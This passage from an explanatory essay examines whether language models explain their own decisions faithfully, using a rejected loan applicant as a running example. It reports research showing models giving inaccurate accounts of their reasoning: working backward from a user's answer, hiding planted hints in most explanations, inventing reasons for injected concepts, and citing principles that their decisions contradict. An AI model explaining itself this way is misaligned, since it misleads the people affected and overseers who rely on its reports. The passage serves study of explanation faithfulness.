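In the third case, the user gave Claude the cosine problem again and claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude's last step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so reaching 4 required a cosine of 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. Claude wrote down 0.8, although the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76. The trace shows that Claude worked backward from the user's answer to the cosine, even though its written steps find the cosine first and then arrive at that answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, Claude moved away from 0.8. When they changed the user's number, Claude consistently produced steps that led to the new one.

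The third case should worry a lender more than the second, because a false claim about a calculator is easy to catch. If an underwriter wrote "looks like a refusal to me" at the top of the van driver's file, the model could produce several sensible steps ending in "refuse" solely because of that remark. The traces don't show how often this happens. The researchers chose artificial problems and had a good idea of what they would find. Their method also can't explain why Claude paid attention to the hint.

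### People who explain choices they did not make

Psychologists found similar mismatches in people long before there were language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a shop display where 52 people judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

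Another experiment in the same article is closer to the van driver's problem. Students read a woman's job application and rated her on qualities such as intelligence and likeability. The application varied between students in whether she was attractive, had good grades, had been in a serious car accident or had spilled coffee at the interview. The students then estimated how much each item had influenced their ratings, and the researchers compared the groups to work out each item's actual influence. The students' estimates were accurate for intelligence but not for the other qualities. People who had not read the application also guessed how such items would affect a person's ratings, and their guesses were very close to the students' estimates.

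So the students probably answered from common beliefs about what influences people, which an outside observer could also have applied. Their explanations were right when those beliefs were right, as they were about grades and intelligence.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) went further and had people explain choices they had not made. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* describes how 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times per participant used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected one instead. Participants noticed immediately in about 13 per cent of these trials. Including those who later claimed to have suspected something, the figure was no more than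 26 per cent. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made, which psychologists call choice blindness. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph, such as liking the woman's earrings when the woman they had chosen wore none.

These studies show that a fluent, sincere explanation can come from general beliefs about causes. They also suggest that language models, which learn from human explanations, can learn people's mistakes about their own reasons. If loan officers rejected applicants because of their address but sincerely blamed their income, a model trained on their letters would learn the same mistake.

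The parallel between people and models has limits. Nisbett and Wilson studied the causes of judgements and behaviour, and they accepted that people know a good deal about what they are feeling or paying attention to. They also designed their experiments to expose mistaken explanations. A person and a model may give wrong reasons through quite different mechanisms. Perhaps the most useful difference is that a lender can rerun its model on the same file with one line changed as often as it likes, whereas nobody can return the shopper to her exact state before she saw the stockings and rearrange the display.

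### What would count as introspection

People seem to know some things about themselves that others don't, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can recognise without watching your own behaviour. If a language model had anything similar, its explanations could be more than educated guesses.

Jack Lindsey, who led the work on 36 + 59, has proposed a definition. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires a model's description of its internal state to meet four criteria:

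- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends on the state, so it would have been different if the state had been different. A model can correctly call itself a language model because it learned the phrase in training, without this kind of dependence.
- **Internality.** The dependence doesn't run through the model's own output. A model that reads back three paragraphs it wrote about bread and concludes that bread is on its mind has done only what any reader could do.
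- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers the fact about its state before putting it into words. If a researcher stimulates the activations for "love" and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may have had an impulse to produce the word and nothing more.

Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on the fourth.

At least one promising result has failed the test of internality. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) reported that after writing a sentence, a model could identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks unlikely words. The model could have done this without knowledge of its own workings, because anyone can guess that a very strange sentence came from a high temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* cites follow-up work by Song and colleagues indicating that the model relied on such surface cues.

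A better test is to compare how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well another model predicts it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and trained other models to predict those responses from records of the first models' behaviour. The first models predicted their own responses more accurately, which suggests that they used information the records didn't contain.

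However, the models failed to predict some properties of their behaviour, typically ones that involved long responses. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or follow-up question would sway their answers, which a user would need to know in the cosine case. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models might predict themselves by simulating what they would do, which is difficult for a long response. Simulation can predict an answer without identifying its cause, so the van driver's model might correctly predict that it would refuse her again and still be unable to explain why truthfully.

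Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, ran a stricter comparison on 21 open models. They tested grammar and word prediction because researchers can directly measure what a model has learned about these from the probabilities it gives to text. A model that gives "the keys are" a much higher probability than "the keys is" has in some sense learned the rule, whatever it replies when asked which is grammatical. If models can introspect, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, but the study found that they did not.

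According to Lindsey, Song's group argues that models are better at predicting whatever resembles them, and a model resembles itself most of all. Two sisters might predict each other's taste in films for a similar reason, without either one looking into her own mind. Lindsey attributes a model's advantage in predicting itself to its privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but he adds that such results don't show any explicit awareness of its own processing.

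### Planting a concept

A language model has learned from many people's descriptions of their thoughts, so asking it about its own can't show whether its answer describes what is happening inside it or imitates what people say. Lindsey therefore put a pattern he had chosen into the model's activations, so that he would know the right answer in advance.

For the concept "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of the activations for other words. The difference is a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on some trials, and asked it to report any it detected. On those trials, Lindsey added the bread numbers to the activations at one layer, from just before the question through the end of the answer. A response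 counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before using the concept word, because a model that had already written the word could have noticed it in its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective strength and at the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lucky guesses can't account for this rate, because none of Anthropic's standard models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't simply make "yes" more likely, since they had no such effect on unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no".

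Even at the best settings, the model still missed the injection or got it wrong four times out of five. After an injection of "ocean", one response denied any injected thought and then continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections tended to take over the answer. For example, "dust" led the model to describe a speck of dust as if it could see one. The explanation in the prompt also seems to have helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 responses suggested any awareness of the injection.

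He also warns against believing the other details in a successful response. The model often added that the thought felt intrusive or out of place. The experiment can confirm that the model detected something and named it, but these added details may be made up.

Another of his experiments resembles the one with the switched photographs. Lindsey gave Claude a sentence unrelated to bread, asked for the first word that came to mind and forced it to reply "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called the word an accident, so it did better than most of the people shown the photographs. But when he injected the concept of bread into its activations before the forced reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the concept after the reply had no such effect.

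This result is the most instructive for anyone who wants to rely on a self-explanation. Claude's answer about its intention depended on its earlier activations, as the grounding criterion requires, but in the same fluent reply Claude invented a reason for that intention.

### What the models detect

Outsiders can't alter the activations of Anthropic's models, so the follow-up studies in 2026 used models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest, versions of Qwen and Llama. At the layer where each model did best, Qwen reported an injection in 54 per cent of usable responses and Llama in 32 per cent. Neither reported one in the control runs, which had no injection (30 runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But neither model named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time at any layer.

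Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual and then guessed a common, concrete word. If they had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, as "flour" is to bread. Lederman and Mahowald compare the models' behaviour to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which a real signal is followed by an invented explanation.

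At one setting where the effect was strong, injections also led Qwen to claim 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a general tendency to agree with odd questions explains only part of the result.

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma, a smaller open model from Google. They found one group of features that promotes a default answer of "no", and another that responds to many different disturbances and suppresses the first, so that the model no longer denies the disturbance. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

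This mechanism is missing from a model that has learned only to continue text. At that stage, Gemma reported an injection around 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one. In another model whose training stages are public, false alarms disappeared only after developers trained it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In Gemma's assistant version, removing the activation pattern behind refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false alarm rate from zero to 7.3 per cent. Developers often train assistants to deny having thoughts or inner states, and Macar and colleagues think this hides some of what the models can detect. Such training also makes a model's answer about its own state depend a good deal on how its developers taught it to talk about itself.

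A lender asks for reasons after the decision, so it needs to know whether a model can report on activations from earlier in the text. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested this on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They injected a concept while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model whether there had been an injection. The probability of "yes" was 0.3 per cent, hardly more than the 0.2 per cent without an injection. When they added a document to the prompt explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability rose to 39.9 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent without an injection.

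So the attention mechanism can carry information about an earlier state, though a model may not use it in its answer. Readings from inside the network showed a strong "yes" that faded in the last two or three layers. But the document's effect was unreliable. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the same document cut accuracy from about 75 per cent to 38 per cent. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. A lender that reworded its question to get more faithful reasons would have little idea which wording to trust.

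*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) is the most direct challenge to all these experiments. When every trial is either normal or injected, "my activations were altered" and "something odd is going on" are true on the same trials. The researchers added a third kind of trial, with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama and Qwen models that had passed the original test often reported these as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't tell altered text from altered activations.

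In the same study, Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. A simple program that saw only the input words predicted the labels just as well. When the researchers changed the labels so they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the performance of the model they tested fell to about what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

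Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments fail to show introspection, not that models lack it. Their standard is high enough to exclude a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some total inside the network passes a threshold. The rule's reports would be accurate and would depend on the internal state, but it would monitor that state only as a smoke alarm monitors a kitchen. Such a detector might satisfy a lender if it responded to the right things. But a loan refusal caused by an applicant's address could be the model's normal way of working, in which case a detector for odd states would not flag it.

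An injected concept is also much easier for a model to identify than the real cause of a decision. The researcher chooses the concept, adds it at a strength found by trial and error and, in most versions, tells the model what kind of thing to look for. The researchers in these experiments never ask a model which part of an ordinary file swayed its decision.

Lindsey describes how Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to make choices using randomly generated weightings of different attributes. The models could then report these weightings accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training improved the reports. Because the weightings were random, the models could not have taken them from human explanations. This is probably the best evidence so far that a developer could train a model to describe how it decides.

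Singh and colleagues point out that the models may have stored facts about themselves during training, instead of observing each decision as they made it. A lender's model that had stored such facts might correctly report that it usually gives card debt twice the weight of time in the job. That would help the van driver if the model had treated her application in the usual way, but the model would give the same report even if it hadn't.

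## How self-explanations are tested, and how faithful they prove

A lender can test its model's explanations without knowing whether the model can introspect. For most tests, it only has to change something, rerun the model, see whether the decision changes, and compare the result with the model's explanation. Researchers have changed the input, the reasoning text and the author of the explanation. A model that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another.

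### Planting a hint

Suppose someone adds the line "The branch manager thinks this is a refusal" to the van driver's file. If the model approves her without the line and refuses her with it, the line changed the decision, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers usually run this test on multiple-choice questions. They ask each question with and without a hint that points to one option, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the model reports using it.

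Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced a method that plants a bias in the prompt and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. Some of their prompts included an answer from a supposed expert, and others included worked examples in which the positions of the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted towards those the bias favoured, but their chains of thought gave other reasons.

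Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these with six types of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and an answer in the question's metadata. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that hid the hint were longer than those that admitted it, so length is not a sign of honesty. When further training made the models use hints more, they admitted it less than 2 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without such training, but they tested only hints that gave a user's opinion.

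Young repeated Anthropic's test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. In those cases, the rate at which models admitted using the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for a recent DeepSeek model. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9 per cent for hints that gave a user's opinion, the type most like the branch manager's remark.

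A keyword count found an admission of the hint's influence in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the influence and then suppress mention of it, but the final answers may omit it simply because they are summaries. In either case, a lender that sent the van driver only the final answer would usually be withholding the part that mentions the manager.

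These percentages are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an admission. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the user-opinion hints, some of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. The rates also depend on the kind of hint. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 admitted 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

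A hint test can only detect influences that a researcher thought to plant. A model that always admits to following the branch manager might never mention the applicant's address, even if the address influenced its decision. The test also stops working once models learn to ignore hints, because the hints no longer change their answers. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company conceded that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

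Some researchers also think the test is too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It takes cases that the hint test labelled unfaithful, replaces the entire chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on the reasoning, so the chain of thought counts as faithful on this measure.

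This is a fair point about what the hint test measures, but it wouldn't help the van driver much. The model might write a sentence about card debt only because the manager had already suggested a refusal, and the refusal might then depend on that sentence. Claude's value for the cosine came from the user's answer in much the same way.

### Cutting or altering the reasoning

The three dots come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A model with 175 billion weights wrote chains of thought for eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers then changed the chains in several ways and recorded the effect on its answers.

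The simplest test was to cut the model's reasoning short and ask for an answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence of reasoning, or none, as it does after the whole text, the rest of the reasoning made no difference to the answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems.

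The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30 per cent of a population owned a television and 24 per cent of those owned at least four, so the right answer was 7.2 per cent. When they changed 24 to 20, the model carried on from there and arrived at 6 per cent. That wasn't one of the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent. Here the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

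A model can also depend on its written reasoning without benefiting much from it. On a set of logic questions, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by only 1 percentage point, but the model's answers depended on that reasoning more than in any other task tested except the algebra problems.

Two further changes to the text tested whether it helps the model in some way other than through the reasoning it states. Replacing the text with a row of dots didn't help the model, which suggests that the benefit doesn't come merely from having more time to compute. Rewording the text left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding information in its choice of words. These results are reassuring about one model in 2023, whose chains of thought averaged four sentences, but it would be risky to assume the same of current models that write hundreds of words.

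*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) extends this approach by examining the model's activations as well as its answer. The method corrupts one step and deletes everything after it, to find the step at which the reasoning has the most influence. It uses only problems that the model got right, so it can't show much about the reasoning behind a mistaken decision.

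Suppose the van driver's model writes that her card debt is too high, and it still answers "refuse" after someone deletes that sentence. The sentence is true if her debt determined the answer before the model wrote anything, and false if her address did, but the test gives the same result in both cases. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the answer is determined can be faithful, and that reasoning the model relies on can be unfaithful. They had no independent way to observe how the model reached its answers, so they treated each test as ruling out one way of being unfaithful.

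### Asking for an edit that would change the decision

The van driver's most useful question is probably "What would I have to change to get the loan?" A model can answer by rewriting her application into one it would approve, and the lender can check the answer by submitting the new version to the model.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) ran this test on ten open models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion weights. Each model classified a text, judging either whether a film review was positive or how two sentences were logically related. It then edited the text as little as possible to change its own verdict, and classified the edited version. The score was the share of edits that changed the verdict. Scores were about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size, after the researchers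 adjusted for the task, the model family and the wording of the prompt.

Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that human readers had marked as evidence. When the researchers told a model to identify its main reasons before editing, its edits became smaller and matched the human-marked evidence more closely, which made the explanations more plausible. But fewer of the edits changed the verdict, so the explanations were less faithful.

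An edit that reverses a model's decision shows that the change is enough to alter the outcome, but not what caused the original decision. The model could get the van driver approved by changing her income from $41,000 to $241,000, even if it had refused her because of her address. One of the study's measures of closeness would rate this edit as excellent because it counts changes to the text, and this one adds a single character. A lender would need a measure that reflects how hard each change is for the applicant.

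Success may not require much self-knowledge either, since almost anyone can turn a positive film review into a negative one by replacing "superb" with "dreadful". To measure a model's knowledge of its own decisions in particular, researchers would have to compare its edits with those of a different model.

### Predicting the model's other decisions

The paper by Mayne and colleagues includes such a comparison, though for ordinary written explanations. To measure how much an explanation helps with prediction, they show an observer a model's answer to one case and ask for a prediction about a second, similar case. The observer makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. They then calculate

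normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers correctly predict 70 per cent of a lending model's decisions without its explanations and 79 per cent with them. The explanations have added 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the gain is 0.30. A gain of 1 would mean that observers with the explanations made no mistakes, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made their predictions less accurate. Dividing by the possible improvement matters because an observer who is already right 95 per cent of the time can't improve by 9 points.

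The researchers tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five other language models acted as observers and predicted the decisions. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the second case in each pair was another real record that differed from the first in at most two respects, so the observers didn't have to predict decisions about implausible, made-up people.

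Every model's explanations helped overall, with gains ranging from 11 to 37 per cent. The best explanations therefore corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. The average gain varied widely by subject, from 43 per cent for diabetes to 6 per cent for moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, one of Google's Gemma models had a gain of −30 per cent, so observers would have done better to ignore its explanations.

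Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer twice. For one Qwen model, the researchers calculated that an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 78 per cent. The actual gain was 36 per cent, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

The researchers classed between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations as highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Its explanation would have led any reader to predict that it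 would go straight on again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

A single pair of answers might be due to chance, and the 5 to 15 per cent probably includes cases the observers would have got wrong even without the explanation. Still, the pedestrian case shows the risk to a rejected applicant, because the stated principle is respectable and nothing in the first answer would make a reader doubt it.

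The researchers also checked whether misleading explanations were more common when particular facts changed between the two cases. In the income data, changes in race, sex or age made no difference, but changes in education did. In the breast cancer data, a change in radiation therapy made a misleading explanation 1.83 times as likely. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have trouble describing how they use complicated evidence, rather than that they are hiding prejudice. Experiments on job applicants and borrowers test for hidden prejudice more directly.

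### Predicting a decision and revealing its cause

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing what caused the decision. It might describe what any sensible decision-maker would do, which is often what the model does. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer.

The models' own explanations were slightly better than other models' explanations of the same answers. For the leading GPT-5 models, the average gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other models. The difference was smaller in the other four families, and smallest for Gemma 3, at 1.7 percentage points. So another model, given only the case and the answer, could provide about nine-tenths of the benefit.

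Part of this benefit seems to come from correcting the observers' tendency to predict too many changes in the model's answers. When the model's answer had stayed the same, one observer wrongly predicted a change 35 per cent of the time without explanations and 18 per cent with them. An explanation that merely gives the usual reasons for an answer could help reduce these errors.

The remaining few points suggest that a model does convey something about itself. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently she had joined the company, while Claude also cited her pay, age and education. Five observers had to predict GPT-5.2's answer for a similar employee with more education and longer service. All five were right when given GPT-5.2's explanation and wrong when given Claude's. The Gemma models' advantage is small,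 but it can't come from rereading a chain of thought, because they don't write one before answering.

If a loan applicant wants to know whether paying off her credit cards will get her the loan, a good prediction is enough, wherever it comes from. But she needs to know what caused the decision if she suspects that the lender turned her down because of where she lives.

The gain is also an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that it may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. An applicant who receives a single letter can't tell whether it is misleading.

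In the Qwen models, the explanations written for users helped observers predict behaviour better than the chains of thought did, even though Young's keyword count found that final answers usually leave out the hint. The two results are compatible. The explanations averaged 135 words and the chains of thought 722, so observers could find the main factors more easily in the explanations, but a planted hint is the kind of thing that a short explanation of the main factors would leave out.

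### Whether larger models are more faithful

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models were mostly less faithful. On seven of their eight sets of questions, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, the largest models relied least on their written reasoning, particularly when the sums were easy. Kalyvas and colleagues found the opposite, with faithfulness improving greatly each time model size doubled. Other studies that Mayne and colleagues cite have found positive, negative and mixed trends.

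Their own results depend on the family:

| Family | Models compared | Normalised gain (%) | Highly misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights | 11.0 and 35.6 | 15.1 and 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion and 27 billion weights | 17.5 and 34.9 | 12.9 and 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | nano and 5.2 | 32.8 and 34.7 | 8.4 and 7.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku and Opus | 26.8 and 28.4 | 8.8 and 6.4 |
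| Gemini 3 | Flash and Pro | 30.8 and 28.4 | 5.8 and 7.8 |

Very small models give poor explanations, but size seems to matter little beyond a modest level. The Gemma model with 4 billion weights already had a gain of 36.5 per cent, the highest of all 18 models. Longer reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly and GPT-5.2 not at all. In Young's hint tests, a model's family and training method predicted its honesty better than its size did.

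Much of the disagreement probably arises because the tests measure different things, so both results can be correct. A model that can add two numbers without writing anything down will give the same answer when researchers delete its working, so it scores badly on Lanham's test. The same ability should help it find the word that makes a film review positive or negative, so it scores well on Kalyvas's. The 12-point increase per doubling can't continue for long, since a model that succeeds 64 per cent of the time would reach 100 per cent after three doublings.

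A chain of thought can be useful for some purposes without being fully faithful. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argue that it can be highly informative for someone watching for misconduct even if it leaves things out.

### Whether the tests suit language models

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations, because many were designed for simpler systems. They made three main criticisms.

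The first problem is that language models are partly random. If the model refuses the van driver on one run and approves her on the next, a changed decision after an edit is weak evidence that the edit caused it. The second is that models react to trivial changes. Removing a comma can change an answer, and so can asking for an explanation, so the model may decide somewhat differently when it has to explain itself than it does in the lender's normal use. The third is that models can fill gaps from what they learned in training. A model may still call a review positive after researchers have deleted every positive word from it. Its explanation may have been wrong to cite those words, or the model may have guessed once they were gone. Deletions can also make the text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

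These are good reasons to distrust a test that consists of one run and one deleted word, but weaker reasons to distrust repeated tests with realistic inputs. Researchers can run each case many times and compare a meaningful edit with a meaningless one, such as an extra space. Mayne and colleagues measured the effect of randomness in two models and used real records to avoid strange inputs. They also tried three wordings of the prompt on one model and got gains between 26 and 30 per cent, so that result at least doesn't depend much on the wording.

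The complaint about asking for explanations is harder to answer, because an explanation that comes before the answer can influence it. Mayne and colleagues varied whether the model explained itself before or after answering. A lender should therefore test the same arrangement it uses with applicants. Good results from a model that always explains itself first may not apply if the lender's software normally returns only "refuse" and requests reasons only when someone complains.

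### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training can't reward a true explanation over a false one that reads equally well. But if the tests above show what changed a decision, researchers can use that result as the correct answer when training a model to explain itself.

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simple way to train a model to explain its decisions in three classification tasks. The researchers identified a word that influenced each decision, put it into a template to form an explanation, and trained the model on these explanations. They call the explanations "pseudo-faithful" because nobody has faithful ones to train on.

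Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used a version of the hint test. They gave a Qwen model with 8 billion weights multiple-choice questions that ended in a line such as "Hint: A". They then removed the hint and recorded whether the model's answer changed, and to what. A copy of the model, trained to predict these results, got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time on new questions. Without this training, the model was right 8.9 per cent of the time, mainly because it hardly ever predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, when in fact this happened in about half the cases. A Llama model of the same size, trained on the same results to predict Qwen's answers, was right 58.1 per cent of the time.

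The lead over Llama suggests that a model has an advantage in explaining itself, which fits the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found. But the advantage may come from similarity between the explaining model and the one it explains, rather than from access that only the model itself has. In another of Li's experiments, models learned to describe features inside a Llama model. A closely related version did as well as the model itself, while a much larger Llama did worse.

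Li and colleagues trained only the copy, so its explanations are about the decisions of the unchanged original. A lender could likewise use one model to make decisions and a trained copy to explain them. The researchers trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so their results don't show that learning to report the effect of hints also makes a model better at explaining other things. They also want people to check these explanations against direct experiments whenever the stakes are high.

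In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention what influenced their answers in ordinary written explanations. In one question, Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers insert a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and check whether the answer changes. The model gets a reward of 1 if its explanation mentions the word when it changed the answer, or leaves it out when it didn't, and 0 otherwise. The inserted word changes the answer in exactly half the training cases, so a model that always mentions it gets no more reward than one that never does.

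They scored the results by the correlation between influence and mention, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Before training, both models, a Llama and a Qwen with 8 billion weights each, scored close to zero. After training, the models scored 0.54 and 0.40 on inserted words. A model that mentions the word half the time would be right in about 77 per cent of cases at the first score and 70 per cent at the second.

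The researchers also trained the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became fairly good at this, but they still failed to mention the word in their explanations, and often wrote that it had made no difference.

For hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the paper gives the same scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, which may be an error. The researchers also labelled the influential words before training and didn't update the labels as the models changed. They acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from the models' decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which reduces the risk of a false mention but gives the reader less information.

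The training carried over well to new sets of questions but poorly to new kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, the Llama model scored only 0.18 on hints about someone's opinion, and the Qwen model showed no transfer. Neither model showed any transfer from opinion hints to inserted words. If this holds for larger models, a lender that trained its model to disclose the influence of a manager's remark would have little reason to expect it to disclose the influence of an applicant's address.

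## What models leave out when they judge job applicants and borrowers

Real applications already contain details that might sway a model, such as the applicant's name, college, grammar or religion. Researchers test for their influence with counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an application that differ in one such detail.

The method is older than language models. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported sending employers otherwise identical résumés under different names. Résumés with white-sounding names got about 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

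### One résumé under two names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran a similar experiment on eight language models, using just over 100 real résumés from people in information technology. They gave each résumé a name and pronouns suggesting a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked the model whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against discrimination, one of which prohibited favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them.

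In a bare version of the test, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. The researchers then added details that a real employer's prompt might contain, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture copied from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and white candidates for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Across models and settings, the gaps in interview rates reached 12 points. Wherever such gaps emerged, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The racial gap among employers in 2004 had favoured white candidates.

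The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted every passage about diversity from the text of Meta's careers page, so the page's praise of diversity doesn't seem to explain their direction.

Small changes to the prompt affected racial gaps in ways that an employer would have struggled to predict. Three leading commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's details and they answered only "yes" or "no". Asking them to reason briefly before answering largely removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

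Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and for female candidates. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never cited either as a factor.

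In one pair, the model accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker on the same résumé. It described her government experience as transferable to a technology company, but counted the same experience against him. It also criticized the résumé's format in both cases. A recruiter who saw only one of these assessments would have had little reason to object to it.

Removing names does not always solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks took the names off the résumés and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. Candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, did better than those linked to Georgetown or Emory, by up to 7.6 points on average. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. The researchers' remedy provides the best evidence that they were.

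### Moving activations to a midpoint

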